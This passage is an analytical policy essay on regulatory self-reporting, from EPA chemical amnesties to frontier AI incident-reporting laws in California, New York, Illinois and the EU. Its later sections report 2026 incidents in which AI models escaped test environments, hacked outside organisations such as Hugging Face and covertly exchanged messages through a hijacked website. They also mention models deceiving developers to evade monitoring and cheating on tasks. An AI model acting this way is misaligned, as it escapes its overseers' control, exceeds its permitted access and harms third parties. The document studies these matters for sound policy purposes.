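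Repeat checks work best on something that is still there to measure. A chimney that was smoking last week is probably smoking today, but a near-accident is over in minutes. To check incident reports, an authority has to rely on records made at the time, so it would need the right to read those records and a rule that firms keep them.

Researchers also learn less from a trial when few firms have to file. If a duty applies to six firms, there are only 20 ways to choose three of them for the test group. Even if all three filed and none of the others did, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

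An authority can still randomise within a company. Suppose a company has 200 sites and reports incidents at ten. Inspectors choose 40 of the other 190 at random, read their records and find unreported incidents at two. That suggests unreported incidents at nine or ten of the 190 sites, so the company is reporting at only about half of the sites where it should. With just two finds, the estimate is very rough, and the true number could be anywhere from a few sites to about 30. But because the sample is random, the estimate does not depend on which incidents attracted attention, as a count of tips or self-disclosures would.

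## Amnesties and lower penalties for firms that come forward

Random inspections can show how much firms leave out, but they are a poor way to find one old toxicity study in a company archive. An authority that wants the study may do better by lowering the penalty if the company hands it over. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm reports itself if the penalty for doing so is slightly less than the fine it expects for staying silent. US agencies have tried versions of this approach for chemical studies, pollution, missed merger filings, price-fixing and pilots' mistakes.

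### A fixed price for late chemical studies

By 1991, EPA believed chemical companies were holding back studies they should have reported under section 8(e) of TSCA. Recent enforcement cases suggested some companies were weighing worrying results against other evidence and wrongly dismissing them. Companies complained that EPA had changed its reading of the law, which EPA denied. They also said the high penalties discouraged them from searching their own files, much as Arlen's theory of monitoring would predict.

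EPA responded with a one-time offer, set out in the *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that signed up had to search its files and submit any reportable studies. It paid $15,000 for each late study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for each other late study, up to a total of $1 million. In return, EPA waived all other civil penalties for reporting those studies late.

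The maximum legal penalty was then $25,000 a day, so a company could in theory owe $9.1 million for submitting a single study a year late. EPA would rarely have sought that much. But even a company that expected a fine of only $100,000 would save money on average by coming forward and paying $6,000 if it thought its chance of being caught was above 6 per cent.

The offer was most generous to the companies with the most to report. A company reached the $1 million cap after 167 ordinary studies and could report the rest without further penalty. The penalty also didn't increase with delay, so a company paid the same for a study it had withheld since the duty began in 1977 as for one from the previous year.

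EPA said it would pursue companies that did not participate, and it kept the right to impose ordinary penalties if a participant wrongly decided that a study was not reportable. A company official also had to certify that the final report was complete.

EPA softened the terms within three months, after hearing from industry. The original agreement treated every late study as a violation. Under EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991), companies neither admitted nor denied breaking the law, and if EPA penalised them again, everything they had submitted would count as one prior violation. EPA also moved the deadline from October 1991 to February 1992 and promised a guide based on about 150 past submissions.

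### What the response says about earlier silence

EPA had settled with 123 participating companies by 1996, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. That is a large number, given that EPA now expects only about 35 companies a year to submit section 8(e) notices. Nearly all of those are large or medium-sized, because most notices come from toxicity tests that small firms cannot afford. The industry has changed since 1991, but the 123 settlements suggest that failing to report was common among companies that tested chemicals.

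The number of late studies is less clear. EPA received 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, but this total combines studies from the amnesty with ordinary notices.

A separate count would not equal the number of earlier violations either, because companies had a reason to submit studies that might not have been reportable. Suppose a company saw a 10 per cent chance that EPA would later find a study, decide that it was reportable and impose a $100,000 fine. Withholding the study would cost $10,000 on average, so submitting it for $6,000 was cheaper, even if the company thought the law did not require it to report. Once a company had reached the cap, it could add more such studies for free. EPA said it did not want companies to treat a "data dump" as their best strategy.

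A count would also miss whatever companies withheld. In about 1991, EPA offered to accept late studies of human effects for a penalty of $15,000 each, but it learned of DuPont's 1981 blood tests only in 2001, from a lawyer opposing the company.

EPA also learned from the programme that its own guidance needed work. It proposed new guidance in 1993 and finished it in 2003, when it also extended the reporting deadline from 15 to 30 days. Some of the earlier failures to report were therefore probably due to honest disagreement over what counted as a substantial risk.

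### The terms of the Audit Policy

Since December 1995, EPA's Audit Policy has offered lower civil fines to companies that report their own violations of federal environmental law. A fine usually has two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one that takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. EPA waives the first part for a company that comes forward but normally still collects the second.

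*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) lists nine conditions for the full waiver. The company must find the violation through an audit or a compliance system, not through monitoring the law already required. It must tell EPA within 21 days of discovering the violation and before EPA announces an inspection. It normally has 60 days from discovery to fix the problem and repair any harm, and it must prevent a recurrence and cooperate with EPA. The company cannot use the policy if the same facility had a similar violation in the past three years, or if another of its facilities had one in the past five. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm or imminent danger, or that broke an earlier order or settlement.

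A company that found the violation by chance but meets the other eight conditions gets a 75 per cent reduction in the first part of the fine. The EPA also agrees not to recommend prosecution of companies that act in good faith, provided no actual harm occurred.

EPA collects the money a firm saved by breaking a rule, which removes the reason to break it deliberately and then confess. A factory that skips $20,000 worth of water tests and reports itself pays the $20,000, so it is no better off than if it had done the tests.

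The policy is still in force. Since December 2015, companies have had to disclose through an online portal that processes the reports automatically, according to the National Law Review. Kelley Drye's *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy Key Compliance Takeaways* (2025) says EPA will also waive the savings part of the fine if it considers the amount insignificant.

### Which violations firms disclose

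In a 2004 study, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those that regulators found. Stafford reports that over 90 per cent of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping, and that the typical one was relatively minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested that some companies might be disclosing these as "red herrings" to distract regulators from worse problems.

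The terms of the policy could produce this pattern without any such trick. Suppose the part of the fine based on the seriousness of the violation is $100,000. A company that saved $20,000 by breaking the rule pays $20,000 if it discloses and $120,000 if it is caught, so disclosing is cheaper on average only if the chance of detection is above 17 per cent. If a late form saved the company only $200, disclosing is cheaper at any chance above 0.2 per cent. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm, so the disclosures would probably include few of those.

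The term "reporting violation" can sound more trivial than it is. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) includes failures to report toxic emissions among reporting violations. A factory that never filed with the Toxics Release Inventory has kept the public from learning what it releases. Some companies also disclosed more direct breaches, such as sending hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or failing to install pollution controls.

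### Whether inspections prompt disclosure

If disclosure depends on the fear of getting caught, companies that face more inspections should disclose more. Stafford tested this on about 631,000 US facilities that handle hazardous waste, of which 325 disclosed a violation in 2001. Facilities inspected more often in the previous five years were more likely to disclose. In a 2008 study, Short and Toffel also found that disclosure was associated with more inspections and enforcement.

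*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections increased disclosure. It compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. But the companies that were caught had probably had many inspections too, since inspections are a common way to get caught. A better test would compare companies that disclosed with companies that had neither disclosed nor been caught, and Stafford's study is closer to that.

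Stafford found more disclosures in states that shield self-reporting companies from civil penalties. State audit privilege laws, which only keep a company's audit documents out of court, had no detectable effect. That fits Arlen and Kraakman's doubts about such privileges, though a privilege may lead companies to audit more without disclosing more.

The policy clearly brought in only a small share of violators. In 2001 regulators inspected about 3 per cent of the hazardous waste facilities and found violations at roughly a third of those. If the uninspected facilities broke the rules only a tenth as often, about 20,000 of them were in violation, compared with the 325 that disclosed. The true figure is uncertain because inspectors choose facilities they suspect.

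### How disclosers behave afterwards

Disclosing a violation can also make a company less likely to be inspected. Stafford estimated that a disclosure in 2001 cut the chance of an inspection in 2002 by four-fifths on average. For a typical facility with a poor record, the chance fell from 15.3 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A company could therefore disclose a late form and commit worse violations while inspections are less likely, as in the red herring theory.

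Toffel and Short tested that theory by matching 688 facilities that had disclosed with about 19,300 that had not. The matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. If the disclosures were mainly red herrings, accidents such as spills should have become more common afterwards. Instead, one-off releases of toxic chemicals at the facilities that disclosed fell by 20 per cent relative to the others, or by about 0.35 a year from an average of 1.7.

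The improvement came from facilities with clean recent records, where releases fell by 23 per cent. Facilities with recent violations showed no clear change. They may have disclosed to improve their reputation, or they may have lacked the skill to act on what their audits found.

Toffel and Short found a smaller reduction in inspections than Stafford did. Clean Air Act inspections fell by an average of 17 per cent after a disclosure, mainly at facilities with clean records. They found no reduction at facilities with poor records, where Stafford had found the largest. The studies cover different laws, and Stafford looked only at the following year, while Toffel and Short followed facilities for up to five years. Stafford also assumes that state immunity laws affect inspections only by encouraging disclosure. The smaller estimate seems more credible, because it is hard to believe that one disclosure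 almost eliminates inspections at a facility with a poor record.

The fall in releases doesn't prove that disclosing made facilities safer. A new manager who wants to clean up a plant might start audits, disclose old violations and replace leaking tanks at the same time, and matching facilities on past inspections wouldn't account for that. The facilities also reported their own releases, but a plant that has just started looking for problems should find more spills, which makes the recorded fall more convincing.

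In the version published three years later, also called *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that disclosers improved their legal compliance as well, and concluded that the lighter enforcement was warranted. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, they found in another study that surveillance by regulators did more than threats to make firms keep their promises to police themselves.

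### One free mistake in merger control

The US merger agencies go further than EPA and usually don't fine a firm for its first inadvertent failure to file if it promptly corrects the mistake. FindLaw's *Recent Penalties for HSR Non-Compliance* already described a version of this practice when the maximum fine was $11,000 a day, about a fifth of today's. According to the FTC, the firm still has to make a separate filing for each violation and pay the usual fee each time.

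Regulators who forgive a missed filing expect the firm to improve its procedures. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, first missed a filing because it did not add newly acquired shares to those it already held, which the FTC calls a common mistake. It made a corrective filing and promised to set up a compliance programme, but later failed to file again.

The agencies are much less forgiving the second time. The investor Okumus said his failure to file for shares in the internet company Web.com was inadvertent. He still agreed to pay $180,000, because he had already missed a filing for the same company's shares in 2014, according to LexBlog. A first pardon isn't guaranteed either. Ryan Cohen reported an inadvertent violation and still paid almost $1 million.

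A firm that has used up its pardon has more to lose by reporting a second mistake. If it expects to pay $180,000 if it comes forward and $2 million if it is caught, it will stay silent unless it thinks the chance of detection is at least 9 per cent. The agencies could keep such firms reporting by charging a modest, predictable penalty when they report a second mistake. No published study has measured how many corrective filings the current policy produces.

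### What confessions reveal about cartels

Companies that fix prices together have a stronger reason to confess, because each knows that another might do so first. Under the US leniency programme, which the Justice Department made much more generous in 1993, the first cartel member to confess can escape prosecution while the others face heavy penalties.

Nobody can count the cartels that remain secret, so evaluators have to infer their number from the ones that are discovered. Suppose 100 cartels exist, each year the authorities find 20 and companies form 20 new ones, and cartels end only when the authorities find them. The table shows what would happen if a leniency programme doubled the chance of detection, halved the number of new cartels, or did both.

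| Effect of leniency | Found per year before | Found in the first year after | Found per year in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection only | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Fewer new cartels only | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Both | 20 | 40 | 10 |

A jump in cartel discoveries followed by a fall below the old level suggests that leniency both exposes cartels and deters them. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, formally modeled this pattern and applied the model to every cartel case the US government brought over 20 years. The pattern around the 1993 leniency reform was consistent with both effects.

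This evidence is indirect and comes from a single reform, and other changes in the mid-1990s could have contributed. Research on the European Commission's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996, found no clear sign that it made collusion harder, although the data ended soon after a major revision in 2002.

The method could help evaluate amnesties for missed filings. If corrective filings jump after an authority offers an amnesty, the jump shows only that firms are admitting old failures. A later fall below the pre-amnesty level would suggest that firms had also begun to miss fewer filings, provided they were still as willing to report the ones they missed.

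The success of cartel leniency is harder to repeat with mandatory filings, because a company that has hidden its own toxicity study has no partner who might confess first. An unreported merger has two parties, and an authority could pardon only the first to confess, but both usually wanted the deal and may still have money at stake in it. An employee who knows about the hidden study is more like a nervous cartel member, if the law rewards or protects employees who report.

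### Pilots who report to another agency

The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, launched the Aviation Safety Reporting Program in 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and dangerous situations. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish the people who file them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned.

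A pilot who sends NASA a report of an inadvertent violation within ten days also gains some protection. If the FAA later discovers the violation by other means, it can still record it, but it generally won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

Under the Audit Policy, a company must come forward before the regulator finds the violation. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, by contrast, can file a report for protection in case a controller noticed. Because the report goes to NASA, the pilot also does not have to trust the FAA to ignore a confession it has already read. Arlen and Kraakman saw the need for such trust as the weakness in audit privileges.

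There is little evidence that the programme works, though it is often cited as a model. Toffel and Short note that in 2004, almost 30 years after the programme began, congressional auditors found that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme to evaluate it. The number of reports is no substitute for an evaluation, because it rises both when flying becomes more dangerous and when pilots become more willing to report.

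The pilot also has less reason to hide the facts than a company does. Reporting takes a few minutes and may protect the pilot's licence. A company that reports a dangerous product may lose sales or face customer lawsuits, even if the regulator promises not to fine it. When reports go to a body separate from the regulator, the regulator may not know which firm reported a problem, so it cannot quickly order that firm to fix it.

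### Whether leniency rewards violators

The main objection to all these programmes is that they reward people for breaking the law and produce mostly trivial reports. The charge of rewarding violators fits the chemical amnesty best. A company that had kept a profitable product on the market by hiding a study paid $6,000 and kept the profits, because EPA did not try to recover them. EPA accepted this to get the data. It limited the damage by calling the offer a one-time event, since companies that expect another amnesty have a reason to wait for it.

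The Audit Policy takes back what firms saved by not complying, so they gain less from leniency. Leniency can still make firms less careful. In Stafford's model, a lower fine for disclosed violations leads some firms to audit and disclose more but is likely to reduce overall spending on pollution control. Toffel and Short's results are somewhat reassuring about firms that disclosed, but they don't cover firms that became careless because they knew they could confess later. Only about one in 1,000 regulated facilities disclosed in 2001, so that effect was probably small.

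The evidence that these programs attract mostly trivial reports is stronger, at least for the Audit Policy. But what firms report depends largely on a program's terms. EPA excluded serious harm from the Audit Policy and received mostly paperwork violations, while its chemical amnesty asked for evidence of serious hazards and drew in 123 companies. An authority that wants reports of serious incidents therefore has to offer some penalty reduction for them, even though forgiving a serious incident is harder to defend in public.

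A regulator also has to read the reports it receives. In October 2025, EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 chemical risk notifications, equal to over five years of section 8(e) notices at the current rate. It sent more than 900 to other parts of the agency. Until EPA reviewed these warnings, it could do little more with them than if companies had never submitted them.

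## What the law requires AI developers to report

US chemical companies must report evidence that a product poses a substantial risk, whether or not anyone has been hurt. New state AI laws mostly require a report only after serious harm has occurred. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of it and take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act covers many of the same companies under different definitions, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

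### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the Californian law, requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. But the state can fine only "large" developers, those whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with less revenue that trained such a model with investors' money would have to report an incident but would face no fine under this law for failing to do so.

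The EU duty falls on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such models include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state threshold (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident |
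| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Open to the public | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No; summary from 2028 | No; summary from 2029 | Generally not |
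| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million (engrossed bill) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's deadline is stricter than California's because it is shorter, at 72 hours rather than 15 days, and because it can start earlier. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, but the law does not define "discovers". Suppose engineers find logs on 1 March that strongly suggest a reportable incident, and the company's investigation confirms it on 1 April. The New York report would be due on 4 March, while the company could argue that California's was not due until 16 April.

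The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can choose to sign, replaces the AI Act's "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it is bound only by the Act's vaguer wording.

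The state reports can be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the company was using the model internally. New York's office has express power to ask for more, including information gathered after the incident.

All three states exempt the reports from public records requests. CalMatters points out that California's yearly summary will not identify the models involved. This secrecy makes reporting less risky for a company worried about its reputation, but the states lose the effect Johnson found in workplace safety, where publicity about one employer's fine led others to comply better.

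### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The state laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, with four categories. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) shows that three of these categories require actual harm.

One category of reportable incident covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but only if the access results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft under this category until someone used the copy to hurt people. By then it might be impossible to trace the injury to the theft.

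Developers must also report losing control of a model, but again only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer that lost control of a model for a week and regained it before anyone was hurt would not have to report under this category.

The third category is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized. The laws define this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. On the natural reading, an autonomous cyberattack that cost its victims $900 million and injured nobody would not qualify. Arnold and Llerena object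 that governments will usually know about a disaster of this size without a report.

The remaining category does not require an injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, nor does deception aimed only at a customer.

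Arnold and Llerena apply these conditions to an incident in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have used every available means to finish the task without hiding anything. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, but probably not in a way designed to provoke a real attack on an outsider. The hardest condition to meet is a materially greater risk of catastrophe, because the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident under the state laws.

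Conditions like these can prevent a report even when each one probably holds. If a company's lawyers put the chance of each of three conditions at 70 per cent, and the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 34 per cent. The lawyers could then advise in good faith that the company probably does not have to report. Arnold and Llerena add that officials often need the details in a report to judge whether an incident involved deception or greater risk, yet the duty to report depends on whether it did.

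The older duties to report drug reactions and chemical hazards avoid this problem because a company does not have to establish the danger before it reports.

The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, but a single death is enough. The definition also covers serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches covers cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident had to be reported in the EU but that future incidents may not have to be. One possible gap is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the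 market.

### A threshold that most Claude models fall below

Even a disaster that kills many people may not be reportable if the model that caused it was trained with too little computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

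The state laws may still cover Anthropic. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold, and "most" does not rule out one such model. Anthropic may also have larger models that it has not released.

The duty to report covers only incidents involving a "frontier model", meaning a model above the threshold. If a Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations helped someone kill 60 people with a biological weapon, California would encourage Anthropic to report it but would not require it to. The same limit applies to the safety framework that a large developer must publish and to the reports that developers must publish when they release a model. These duties would therefore not apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026.

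Some Claude models could still be covered if Kaplan's figures left out any later training. The laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training by trial and error) or other material changes. For example, a model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations in its first run and 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning is covered because its total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

Other computing is harder to classify. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists techniques that improve a model but are often left out of the total by regulators, such as generating artificial training data and distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, keeps it private, and uses its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10²⁵. The smaller model may be nearly as capable, but the company need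 not report incidents involving it unless the larger model's computing counts towards the smaller model's total. The reporting requirement would still cover incidents involving the larger model.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, so there is no sign that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law, the way some buyers price deals just below merger thresholds.

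Kaplan also says that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. An outsider who relied on them to calculate a compliance rate for reports under SB 53 would therefore have counted some models that the law doesn't cover.

The lower EU threshold covers more models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is at five times the threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below it. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. If developers can now build strong models with less computing, fewer models could exceed it without any reduction in risk.

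By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can predict whether they will cross the state's computing-power threshold because they plan their training runs, but computing power is hard for outsiders to check. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. He considers it as a basis for limits on AI development rather than for reporting duties, and it doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

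### Notices that do not depend on an incident

Developers must also report some models to authorities or the public even when nothing has gone wrong. Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk. The Act does not require it to stop training while the Commission considers the notice. If the company does not send a notice, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative.

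The state laws instead require developers to publish a transparency report by the day they release a new frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any part outside evaluators played. These reports should be easier to police than incident reports, because anyone can see that a company has released a model and check whether a report came with it. The main uncertainty is whether the model exceeded the computing threshold.

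Companies can use models internally in ways that their public releases do not reveal. Large developers in California must therefore send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company that does fewer assessments has less to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule can reward developers for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously. California partly prevents this by requiring each large developer to publish its framework for assessing the risks of internal use, and by fining those that do not follow it.

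New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. New York can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing, or $365,000 a year. It will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public will at least know which companies accept that they are large frontier developers.

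The US federal arrangement looks more like merger control. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

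A developer that declines a voluntary request breaks no filing duty, but it may have much more to lose than one that ignores SB 53. If a model brings in $10 billion a year, 19 days off the market costs about $520 million in sales. The two arrangements also cover different risks, because testing a model before release does not show a government what goes wrong afterwards.

### What silence could cost

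Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.002 per cent of that, or about ten minutes' revenue. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, a developer that fails to report one incident faces an expected fine of at most $100,000 in California and $150 million in the EU.

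Under California's SB 53, the maximum fine for a single unreported incident also stays the same however long the developer delays, whereas the maximum fine for a missed US merger filing passes $1 million after 19 days. A court could treat a long silence as a more severe violation of SB 53, but a developer that discovers an old failure to report still has little financial reason to correct it quickly.

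The fines may even discourage some reports. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own safety framework, and an incident report may reveal such a failure. A developer that reports such an incident could pay $1 million, while one that stays silent and is caught could pay $2 million, half for breaching the framework and half for not reporting. If the state always obtained the maximum, silence would cost less on average whenever the chance of detection was below 50 per cent. Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, the gap between the two penalties should be much larger. The law sets only a maximum, so the Attorney General could create such a gap by not seeking fines from developers that report promptly.

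The first version of New York's RAISE Act set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amended Act cut both by 90 per cent. The engrossed Illinois bill, an earlier text than the one the governor signed, used New York's reduced amounts. Even $30 million is only 0.06 per cent of $50 billion, so returning to the old fines would not bring the states close to the EU.

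### Auditors and employees

Low fines matter less if an authority is likely to detect violations. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). From 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents it reasonably needs. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did with theirs, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

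The audit also doesn't expressly cover the duty to report incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check compliance with section 10, which covers safety frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report incidents is in section 15. An auditor would review the developer's procedures for identifying incidents, because these belong in the framework, but has no express duty to search for incidents the developer failed to report.

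SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but only if they report a violation. An engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no rule therefore has less protection.

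*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* (Ganz and Koch) adds that legislators cut protection for outside evaluators at the last minute, so a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to keep an evaluator from going to a regulator. Illinois also has whistleblower protections, but New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

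California's whistleblower protections are broader than its reporting duty in one respect, because they refer to "foundation models" in general, with no computing threshold. If Anthropic is a frontier developer, a covered employee could tell the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger from one of its smaller Claude models, even though the company would not have to report an incident involving that model.

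### The case for narrow triggers, and proposals to widen them

California's legislators wanted to learn about the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to protect start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Winshell (2025) writes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. OpenAI and other large companies had opposed an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, arguing that it would chill the AI economy.

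Lawmakers also have a reason to wait until more is known. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while acting too late leaves society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. The need for that evidence is a good reason to avoid detailed safety requirements, but a weak reason to limit incident reports, which are a main source of it.

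A better argument for narrow triggers is that broad ones could produce more trivial reports than officials can review. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt required its own report within 72 hours, a state office could develop a backlog like EPA's. Arnold and Llerena would let developers report less urgent events periodically and in aggregate, and reserve rapid reports for the most severe.

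New York's original law would have required developers to report a broader range of incidents. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the law covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights or a model acting on its own without a user's request. The July 2026 incident would have fitted that definition much more easily than it fits the present one, which New York adopted from California before the original took effect.

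Arnold and Llerena want developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety measures. Regulators could refine this list and investigate after a report. Anthropic's proposals concentrate on regular disclosure instead. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would make frontier developers publish regular reports on their overall risks and have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of them.

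In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover frontier models while they are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. A monitoring requirement would make it harder for developers to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

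However, OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition well, and the definition doesn't require actual harm. But it would leave out a model that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data, and one that copied its own weights to an outside server without breaking into anyone else's systems. OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether legislators could act on it in time.

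## What AI developers reported in 2026 and what others found

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly reached other organisations' websites and computer systems. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one.) The table lists the main public incidents. The last column covers only reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act.

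| Incident | What happened | Who detected it | Public since | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI models broke into another AI company during a test | The victim | 16 July | Yes |
| OpenAI's long-task model | A model in internal use left its isolated environment and posted on a public site | OpenAI | 20 July | Not known |
| Claude security tests | Claude attacked three outside organisations during tests | Anthropic | Summer | Not known |
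| German wiki, spring | OpenAI agents took over a dormant website to exchange messages | Outside researchers, though OpenAI's leadership already knew | 4 September | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems, May | OpenAI agents used a software registry and allegedly tried to exploit a security flaw | Outside researchers | 11 September | No, as of 18 September |
| Real websites, including a police site in July | Claude took actions that Anthropic had not intended | Anthropic | 9 October | Not known |

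### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

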